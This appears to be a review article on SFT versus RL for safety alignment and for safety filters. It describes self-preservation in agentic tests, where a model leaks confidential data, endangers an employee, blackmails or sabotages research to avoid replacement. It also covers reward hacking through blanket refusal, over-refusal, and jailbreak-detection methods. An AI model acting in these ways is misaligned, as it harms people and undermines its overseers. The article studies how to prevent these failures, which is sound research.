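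The researchers looked for a cause in the words "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of thought. They measured the entropy of the DeepSeek model's predictions at these words, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as more continuations become plausible. On AttaQ, entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL, so both methods made the model more decisive about harmful requests. On AIME problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL. The researchers link SFT's larger drop to worse reasoning, but the SFT model did slightly better than the original on AIME, where the drop was measured.

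STAR-1's benefits also depended on the model. On AttaQ, it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 0.39, but raised that of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. The DeepSeek model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote STAR-1's answers, and the text was much more predictable for it than for Granite. As in the experiments on reasoning, SFT worked better with text close to what the model already writes. RL did better on Granite, but its average improvement was only a little over 0.05.

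The comparison between SFT and RL doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Both methods used the same prompts, but the RL run also used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to distinguish good answers from bad ones. A fairer test would use that reward model to choose the SFT answers as well. The paper comes closest to isolating the objective with a third method, contrastive pivot optimization, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning from R2D-R1. On AIR-Bench, it scored 0.55 with Qwen3-8B, against 0.43 for SFT on the same dataset, but with the DeepSeek model both scored 0.41. The training data still differs, because contrastive pivot optimization also learns from unsafe answers that SFT never uses.

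The researchers also didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, so excessive refusal may account for some of RL's lead. They didn't test targeted attacks or models with more than 8 billion parameters. Because they didn't withhold any category of harm from training, the results can't show which method works better on kinds of harm absent from training.

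### The cost of refusing too much

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, measured both safety and refusals of harmless requests. Their method, TARS, starts with light SFT and then uses RL. In the SFT stage, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct learns from about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. The responses don't all have to be safe, because this stage is mainly meant to teach the model to reason before it answers. In the RL stage, the model answers 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, including some harmless ones that sound dangerous.

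The harmless prompts are there because RL for safety has an easy shortcut. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the model soon earned nearly the maximum reward, its responses became very short, and it refused harmless requests too. A refusal is always safe, as is a blank page or a remark about something else. Kim and colleagues therefore used a different reward for each kind of prompt:

r = f · s for harmful prompts, and r = f · h for harmless ones.

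Here f is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, and h is a reward model's rating of helpfulness, between 0 and 1. The safety reward s comes from an automatic moderation system that scores the answer for several kinds of harm. If the worst score m is below 0.1, s is 1, and otherwise s = 1 − m. Refusing everything is no longer a good strategy, because it scores badly on the harmless prompts.

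Kim and colleagues compared TARS with more SFT, with DPO and with RL on answers with no chain of thought. All the methods used the same prompts, and SFT used eight R1 responses per prompt to match RL's eight rollouts. The researchers trained five models with each method, varying the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. They tested the models with automated attacks designed to elicit harmful answers and with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

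TARS gave the best combination of safety and willingness to answer, followed by RL without reasoning, which came ahead of SFT with reasoning. With an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the TARS model responded safely about 90% of the time under one attack and 94% under another, while the SFT model did so about 82% and 70% of the time. A larger share of harmful prompts made the RL models safer but more likely to refuse, but the SFT models' safety barely changed.

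This is better evidence for RL than *Beyond SFT* provides, because the SFT model received as many answers per prompt as the RL model and the researchers checked for excessive refusals. But the SFT model copied R1's answers, which apparently weren't filtered by the reward used in RL. DPO used that reward to rank responses and still did worse than TARS, so access to the scores can't fully explain TARS's advantage. The model's size may also have put SFT at a disadvantage, since Ren and colleagues found that models this small gain little from imitating long reasoning.

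SFT still mattered as a starting point for RL. When Kim and colleagues ran SFT for six passes instead of three, at more than three times the learning rate, the model's responses became less varied and the later RL produced a worse trade-off. The TARS model also adjusted the length of its reasoning to the request, averaging 290 tokens for hate speech requests, which are easy to judge, and 457 for requests for advice that might need a professional.

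### Stock refusals and explained ones

Safety demonstrations often end in almost the same sentence, whatever the request. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful prompts, and half its responses began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless prompts, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of responses.

To see what a model learns from such demonstrations, they fine-tuned one version to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with an unrelated sentence. Within about 100 steps, both versions reproduced their sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts they hadn't seen. The training did carry over to new examples here, but only shallowly. The model learned to recognise harmful prompts and answer them with a stock phrase, which didn't need to have anything to do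 with safety.

Fixed refusals also require a larger change to the model. On the same four prompts, the refusals had an average loss of 6.74, compared with 1.23 for answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request, and their loss was eight times as steep. Training on text that a model would rarely write itself tends to cause more forgetting, so Zhang and colleagues expected the explanations to make safety training last longer.

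They tested this by training models on safety data and then continuing with ordinary SFT. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge rated harmful on a separate set of harmful requests, before and after the additional training. Each row uses a different safety dataset.

| Safety dataset | Fixed refusals | The dataset's own answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
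| SorryBench | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

With every dataset, the models trained on explanations were the safest both before and after further SFT. Their lower rates of harmful responses after further SFT partly reflect lower starting rates, though Zhang and colleagues present the result as better retention. With Do Not Answer, further SFT raised harmful responses by 30 points in the model trained on explanations and by 17 points in the model trained on the dataset's own answers. The explanations clearly taught safety better initially, but the evidence that they made it last longer is mixed. Even the best model gave harmful responses to more than half the requests after further SFT.

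### Teaching the reasons

Developers have also tried teaching models the principles behind safe behaviour. An early example is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024. It uses SFT and then RL to train a model to reason about written safety guidelines before it answers. Kim and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't disclose the details, which makes it hard for others to separate the effects of the guidelines, the SFT and the RL.

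A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and, often, why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) teach models the spec's principles before showing them demonstrations. After pretraining, they train the models on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec, and then use SFT to train them on conversations that follow it.

In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American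 positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations fitted both explanations, so SFT on them alone couldn't determine which one the model would apply elsewhere.

They then used a test of agentic misalignment, which means harmful actions that an AI agent takes to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has an opportunity to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were simple conversations in which the assistant answered one message, so the test was very different from the training. These are the percentages of cases in which the model misbehaved:

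| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 68 | 54 |
| SFT with chains of thought | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5 | 7 |

SFT with chains of thought is modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment. The experiment left out the RL stage, so it can't show how the full method would compare. Li and colleagues also wrote their spec to give guidance on self-preservation, which was the subject of the test, and a more general spec might help less. However, the documents didn't describe a new reward, and training on them didn't involve RL. The improvement came from different text, which the model learned by predicting the next token, as in pretraining.

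More demonstrations can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer to reach the same result. With enough demonstrations that included chains of thought, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misbehaviour without the documents. This is consistent with the documents being an efficient way to convey reasons that a model could otherwise infer from many examples.

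Explaining the reasons behind safety rules also made models less likely to distort them. With a spec of only five rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases, much as Ren and colleagues' models reasoned their way to helping. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

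Anthropic found a similar difference in its own Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. SFT on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses using extra instructions that encouraged Claude to consider its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of responses but explained its decisions more fully in the new set. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

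Claude generated both sets, so the result doesn't come from the advantage of training on a model's own text, which mattered so much for forgetting. Training on examples of correct behaviour wasn't enough by itself, since the researchers had filtered out any response in which the assistant took the unethical option.

A dataset that looked much less like the test worked even better for its size. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the test Claude faces the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Reaching that rate with scenarios resembling the test took roughly 85 million tokens. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's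 constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can therefore make it look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

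Most of these experiments used SFT because it was faster, but Kutasov and colleagues say that RL on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. Claude 4's RL safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, also didn't carry over reliably to work with tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some chat prompts made Claude improve faster on the agentic tests, even though none of the training tasks required a tool.

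The main limitation is that Anthropic tested its own models, mostly on a few kinds of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still take harmful actions in situations they didn't test. They also see training on reasons as an addition to RL, and don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks reward cheating.

OpenAI has applied a similar idea through RL. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic situations. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), the situations came from 12 fields, including medicine, education and law. In one situation, a user wants to write about curcumin as a treatment for Crohn's disease but can't find a clinical study the model mentioned earlier. To respond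 well, the model must admit that it can't verify the study and withdraw the claim.

These examples made up only 5% of the RL data, and a control model was trained on standard RL data alone with the same amount of computation. Jagadeesh and colleagues report improvements on dozens of tests, including in fields the examples didn't cover, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This shows that what a model learns from RL on well-chosen situations can carry over to others. Because the control also used RL, the comparison doesn't show whether SFT on good responses to the same situations would have done as well.

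In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), current models don't yet fully follow the new version, and OpenAI is looking for training methods that would help them absorb its principles.

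The choice of examples remains a problem even when a developer writes its principles down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. As the cheese experiment illustrates, a model can learn such answers without learning which principle should take priority when principles conflict.

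## What happens to a safety filter with fixed labels when risks change?

A guard model that nobody updates misses a growing share of harm as new risks become common, even if it still catches the old ones as well as before. Retraining on new examples fixes most of this, and ordinary SFT has usually been enough. RL has added little in the few experiments that allow a comparison. Training a guard to read its rules from the prompt has helped more, because the developer can then change the rules without retraining. SFT can also teach a guard to do this.

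### Three reasons for missing a new harm

Take a guard that catches 95% of familiar harms and 40% of new ones (the figures are invented). If new harms make up 5% of harmful traffic, its overall catch rate is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 92%.

If they grow to half of harmful traffic, the rate is

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% ≈ 68%.

Misses per 1,000 harmful requests rise from 78 to 325, and new harms account for 300 of the 325. The guard hasn't changed, so a developer who keeps testing it on the original mix of requests will still find that it catches 92% of the harmful ones.

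Several things can keep the catch rate for new harms low:

- The guard's weights are frozen. It learns nothing from the requests that pass through it after training.
- Its risk taxonomy has no category for the new harm. The people who labelled the training data either left out examples of it or marked them "safe".
- It learned surface cues, such as the typical wording of harmful requests. It then misses a familiar harm in unfamiliar words, and may block harmless requests that happen to sound suspicious.

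RL is most likely to help when a guard relies on surface cues. It rewards correct verdicts without prescribing the reasoning, so the guard may learn reasoning that also works on new wording. But a guard can earn the same reward by using a cue that predicts the training labels well, so RL may not stop it from relying on that cue. Frozen weights also limit how well a guard can adapt to new risks, whether it was trained with RL or SFT.

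If the taxonomy has a gap, RL with a reward built from old labels can make things worse. Suppose last year's labels mark a request for help with an illegal betting site as safe, and two of eight rollouts classify it as unsafe. The six rollouts that match the old label get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. Under GRPO, the advantages are +0.58 for "safe" and −1.73 for "unsafe", so training makes the guard less likely to flag the request.

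Two quick tests can help a developer find out why a guard misses a new harm. If the guard catches the harm after the developer adds a rule against it to the prompt, the taxonomy was the problem. If the guard misses an old harm rewritten in a new style, it was relying on surface cues.

### A guard trained on one month of attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested a safety filter using ten months of data from 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests in date order. They made the filter by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the first month's data, with human labels, and did not update it afterward. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

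Any guard can catch more jailbreaks by blocking more requests, so the researchers compared guards at the same false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests a guard blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, the fixed guard caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month. A guard retrained every week on all the data so far caught 99.7% over the whole period, whether the labels came from humans or from the previous week's guard. Retraining with the previous guard's labels reduced the misses from 42 to 3 in every 1,000 jailbreaks, without new human labels or RL.

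Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly. Each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the guard to label nearly all of them correctly, and training on those labels prepared it for the next week's. But a guard that began with a week of human labels instead of a month caught fewer jailbreaks with self-training (97.5%) than without it (98.0%), at a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining only on the half of the data the guard was least sure about, to save money, also did slightly worse than not retraining at all.

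The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. Piet and colleagues produced them by sampling from 76 prompts on a public website according to how popular each was at the time, so the same prompts recur many times. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the guard and don't try to get around it.

The experiment also does not test new categories of harm. The researchers filled most of the jailbreaks with harmful questions drawn at random from one pool, so the wording of the attacks changed over time but the kinds of harm did not. If a new harm fell outside the guard's categories, the guard would label it "safe" and then train on that label, which could entrench the error.

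Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to find attacks unlike anything in the training data. It tests what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a request draws a harmful response, a language model separates the harmful question from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful questions into the same text and flags the text if the responses cover at least five kinds of harm. At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that worked, compared with 0.2% of all jailbreaks for the self-trained guard. But on two kinds of automatically generated attack that the dataset doesn't contain, it caught 79% and 51% of the attacks that produced harmful output, while the self-trained guard caught 14% and 10%.

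A false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, so active monitoring is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking users. Active monitoring also depends on an automatic moderation system to detect harmful responses, and that system has its own fixed list of harms.

### Llama Guard's gains and losses

A new version of a guard may cover some risks better and others worse. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards against rules from more than 150 published policies, including those of social networks, employers, professional bodies and regulators. Language models wrote over 100,000 examples, pairing texts that break a rule with similar texts that don't.

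The scores are F1, which combines recall R, the share of violations a guard flags, with precision P, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Four versions of Meta's Llama Guard show how coverage shifted. The table gives F1 in percent and uses the 8-billion-parameter model for version 3.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 33.1 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
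| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| EU AI Act | 13.0 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 16.1 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |

Later versions covered social media, Meta's own business, better. Across 23 categories from Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 in version 1 to 0.605 in version 4, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech, however, fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. Outside social media, detection got much worse. Version 2 caught 60.2% of the GDPR violations, while version 4 caught 3.4%.

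Kang and colleagues warn of "risk forgetting", but we can't tell from the scores whether training on new categories overwrote old skills. The versions also differ in their underlying models and training data, and Meta may have aimed the later ones at other harms. A guard that flagged everything would score about 67 on a test that is half violations, so the very low scores mostly reflect missed violations rather than false alarms. Missed violations were common among the 19 guards, which averaged 0.701 precision and 0.479 recall on social media.

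### Fifteen new threats in two months

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of the work of updating a safety filter. The Chinese security company Sangfor has run it in production since April 2026. The system deals with both familiar harms in a new form and new categories of harm in ordinary language.

An update starts when Sangfor's staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones, so the guard can't tell them apart by topic alone. The current guard classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example the guard gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, plus some easy ones.

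It then trains a new guard by SFT from the original 1.7-billion-parameter base model, using the data kept from every round so far, which helps protect against forgetting. The system deploys the new guard if it reaches an F1 of 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the guard scores below 90, the system generates new data. If it scores between 90 and 95, or loses more than 5 points on an earlier threat, the system adds a stage of GRPO.

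The system handled 14 of the 15 new threats that Sangfor needed to cover between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that generate examples are weak. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. The paper gives results for six of the threats. Their F1 scores are below, in percent, in the order of the updates.

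| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new form | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second new form | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
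| Third new form | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Updates for other threats raised the guard's score on a new threat by 3 to 11 points before it was trained on any examples of that threat, as the first two columns of scores show. So the guard generalised, but not nearly enough for use.

The original guard also missed many harmful requests on one threat and blocked many harmless ones on another. It caught only 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests. On the second new form, it caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones written the same way. This suggests that it treated the form itself as a sign of danger. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests in this form and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

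Only two of the six rounds used RL. In the fifth round, GRPO raised the score on the new threat from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the scores on all four earlier ones. But it lowered the score on the sixth threat, which wasn't yet in the data, from 73.2 to 68.7. In the first round, GRPO raised the score on one still-unseen category, misinformation about physical harm, from 69.4 to 71.3. RL therefore improved the guard's performance on threats in its data but had no consistent effect on the others.

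Finding a new category can be harder than learning it. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when it detects unusual inputs. The two kinds of misinformation in the table read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never flagged them and never retrained. Sangfor mostly learns of such gaps from its customers. Its system also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ in meaning from the training data, and passes them to staff to judge.

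Sangfor evaluates its own product, and it chose both the threats and the standard for calling one closed. Most of the other guards weren't trained on these threats, so their lower scores are unsurprising. AdaptiveGuard was trained on Sangfor's examples of the four threats its detector flagged, but it still scored lower than Sangfor's guard on all four. The stronger evidence is that the final guard scored between 92 and 97 on tests built from published attacks the system hadn't trained on, with one test for each new form. Its scores on six general safety tests also stayed level or rose slightly.

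### RL for categories missing from the list

A guard that learned to reason about harm through RL might notice a new risk category without an update. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard for text and images to do this, using GRPO and no SFT. Each training prompt listed risk categories, with some randomly removed. If the right category was missing, the guard had to say that none of the listed ones applied and suggest a name for it. The guard earned a higher reward the closer its suggestion was in meaning to the category's real name or a synonym.

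ProGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on seven datasets labelled under five taxonomies, with half the categories removed from each taxonomy. ProGuard scored an F1 between 57 and 68 for recognising that an unsafe example didn't fit the remaining categories. Gemini scored between 15 and 43, usually because it wrongly assigned the example to one of them. Naming the missing category was harder, and ProGuard's suggestions averaged between 6 and 33 on a scale from 0 to 100.

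This tests whether a model can notice a gap in a list, which isn't the same as recognising an unfamiliar harm. ProGuard's training data included examples of every category in its taxonomy, and the researchers only hid some of the category names each time. Gemini, unlike ProGuard, had no training on the task. Yu and colleagues found that neither RL alone nor SFT followed by RL was clearly better, except that RL alone gave shorter reasoning. They didn't test SFT alone, so the results can't show that the guard's ability depends on RL.

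Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, did include that comparison. They trained their guard, also called GSPR, on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total, and each prompt includes the relevant policies. SFT uses 1,383 examples with explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GRPO then rewards the guard for the correct verdict and the correct category. The tests below use four datasets whose taxonomies were not in the training data. Li and colleagues also retrained RSafe, the RL guard from Zheng and colleagues, on GSPR's data. RSafe's prompt always contains the same policies. All figures are average accuracy in percent.

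| | Qwen2.5-7B, safe or unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, category | Qwen3-8B, safe or unsafe | Qwen3-8B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.9 | 54.5 | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| SFT only | 90.2 | 72.6 | 92.2 | 75.2 |
| RL only | 91.0 | 56.1 | 92.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 92.8 | 79.7 | 93.1 | 79.9 |
| RSafe (RL, fixed policies) | 91.6 | 25.2 | 91.8 | 18.5 |
| RSafe's training with changing policies | 92.8 | 74.1 | 93.0 | 72.2 |

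Neither SFT nor RL is clearly better alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL leads SFT by less than a point on the verdict but trails by more than 16 points on the category. With Qwen3-8B, they are almost tied on the verdict, and RL leads by under 3 points on the category. SFT used far less data than RL. Qwen3-8B did nearly as well before this training, so its ability to apply an unfamiliar taxonomy came largely from the base model.

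The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same RL procedure with different prompts. Putting changing policies in the prompt raised category accuracy by about 50 points and the verdict score by just over 1 point. Part of the gain in category accuracy probably comes from the new prompt's instruction to name a category, which RSafe's prompt lacks.

These results also suggest that a guard trained on fixed labels can still work when the categories change. According to Li and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma-9B was trained on a single taxonomy of four policies. On the four unfamiliar datasets, it classified 91.3% of the examples correctly and named the right category for 77.4%, close to GSPR's best results. Llama Guard 3 classified 91.8% correctly but named hardly any of the categories, because it kept using its own output format.

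How far such a guard generalises seems to depend on how new the harm is. A dataset with an unfamiliar taxonomy can still describe harms that guards have often been trained on under other names. The rules in POLY-GUARD are often specific to a profession, and ShieldGemma-9B's F1 on that dataset was 1.9 for finance and 2.8 for law. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when unsafe examples are rare. On Do-Not-Answer, one of the four datasets, the full version of GSPR with Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 92.3% but an F1 of only 47.1.

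### Rules supplied at run time

If a guard reads its rules from the prompt, a developer can respond to a new risk by adding a sentence to the prompt. This fills a gap in the taxonomy as long as the guard follows the new rule even where that rule conflicts with its training.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested whether learning to explain its verdicts helps a safety filter apply new policies. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same safety dataset, one on the verdicts alone and the other on verdicts preceded by DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Then they gave both filters custom policies that weren't in the training data. Some policies banned tax or financial advice, and others allowed material that safety filters normally block, such as slurs in a game.

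The reasoning guard averaged an F1 of 0.878 on the custom policies, against 0.845 for the guard without reasoning. On standard safety tests the scores were 0.841 and 0.832, so reasoning helped more when the rules were new. Nearly all the gain on custom policies came from one of the two sets, whose rules often contradict ordinary safety training. Five hundred examples with reasoning were enough to reach 0.864.

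This improvement of 3–4% came from SFT on richer text, without RL. Adding GRPO on difficult examples raised scores on some tests but made the overall result worse. Adding conversations in which an assistant must keep to permitted topics worked better, raising the average on custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893. Those conversations aren't about safety, but they train the model to follow whatever rules the prompt contains.

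Reasoning also slows a guard down. The verdict-only guard took 0.019 seconds per request, and full reasoning added 171%. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the added time to 35%, but reduced the score on custom policies to 0.854.

Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends entirely on local rules. One company may let its agent email a document to an outside address while another forbids it. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 10,939 training examples. Some change the policy but keep the agent's actions the same, and others do the reverse. The policies contain up to 100 rules, and the guard has to explain its judgement and list every rule the agent broke.

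The starting point was Qwen3Guard, an existing guard with a fixed taxonomy. The 8-billion-parameter version classified 58.9% of 1,000 test cases correctly, half of which were violations. It caught only 26.2% of the violations even with the policy in its prompt, so supplying a rule does little for a guard that hasn't been trained to use it. SFT on the new examples raised accuracy to 88.4%, and a further stage of RL raised it to 89.5%.

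SFT therefore accounts for almost all the improvement, though the exact split between SFT and RL is uncertain because Feng and colleagues evaluated the SFT version with slightly different software. In the 4-billion-parameter model, RL lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 89.3%. RL helped the larger model a little more on DynaBench, a separate test of user-defined rules, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.8%.

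A guard that can read rules may still apply some better than others. DynaGuard-8B, an earlier guard for user-defined policies, scored 80.1% on DynaBench, ahead of AdaGuard, but only 64.1% on AdaGuard's own test. Each guard did better on the test closer to its own training. The policies changed from case to case in both tests, but DynaGuard was trained on conversations and AdaGuard on agents' actions.

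### Rules learned from reported mistakes

Somebody still has to think of the rule and write it down. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for guards that monitor agents. The system collects user reports of wrong decisions, and a language model periodically turns new reports into general rules, such as "even people in confidential jobs may share public information". When a similar case comes up, the system adds the relevant rules to the guard's prompt, leaving its weights unchanged.

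A rule drawn from one report may be wrong or too broad, so the system counts how often later feedback has agreed (s) or conflicted (c) with each general rule. It models the rule's true accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as its confidence in the rule. It passes the rule to the guard only if this confidence exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the system uses the 10th percentile. For a rule that has never been contradicted, the confidence is

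0.1^(1/(s + 1)).

A rule that has always been right scores 0.32 after one confirmation and 0.81 after ten. With a threshold of 0.8, a rule would need ten confirmations in a row. A developer can set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them if a wrong permission would do more damage than a wrong refusal.

Broad rules also fail where similar cases need different answers. For example, colleagues may share routine information, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. When reports about similar cases disagree, the system writes narrower rules for each side. These rules skip the confidence test, because it would tend to suppress the exceptions they describe. The guard receives them with the number of reports for and against them.

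Kim and colleagues report that LiSA beat other memory methods on three tests covering privacy and harmful actions by agents, and that it still worked when 20% of the reports had the wrong label. They also found that the narrow rules contributed most of the improvement. The reports were simulated and covered only cases the guard had got wrong. Real users are more likely to notice a wrongly blocked request than a leak, so a guard that learned from their complaints could become more permissive without becoming safer.

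## Can the limits be reduced without giving up demonstrations?

Developers can reduce all three limits to some extent while still training the model with example answers or a teacher. Giving unlikely tokens less weight in the SFT loss has improved reasoning, but it also makes new facts harder to learn. A teacher that corrects the model's own attempts can cover situations the demonstrations leave out, often with much less compute than RL. If a program can check the answers, SFT followed by RL is a strong choice, as long as the SFT stage is not too long. Risks that appear after training are harder to address, because all of these methods need someone to supply information about the new risks.

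### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare SFT with RL by rewriting the SFT update as if the model had written the answers itself. For a prompt x with example answer y*, the slope of the loss is

∇L_SFT = −E[(1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) · ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model π.

The term 1[y = y*] acts as a reward, equal to 1 if the model's answer matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise. The expression is therefore a policy gradient with this reward divided by the model's probability of writing that answer. Dividing by a probability of 0.5 doubles the reward, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies it by 100. Wu and colleagues argue that this weighting makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit to answers to which it gives low probability.

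The model would write that answer only once in 100 attempts, so the factor of 100 offsets the answer's rarity, and every example counts equally overall. RL has no such factor, so an answer that the model rarely writes has little influence on training.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, removes the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability p:

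L_DFT = −Σ sg(p_t) · log p_t, summed over the tokens of the example.

The symbol sg means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. If p is the probability of a target token, SFT raises the token's raw score, which determines p, in proportion to 1 − p. DFT raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, those values are 0.99 and 0.0099. At 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.25, and at 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.09. DFT therefore barely raises the scores of very unlikely tokens and most strongly raises those of tokens with a probability near 0.5.

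Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

| | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT also helped with programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

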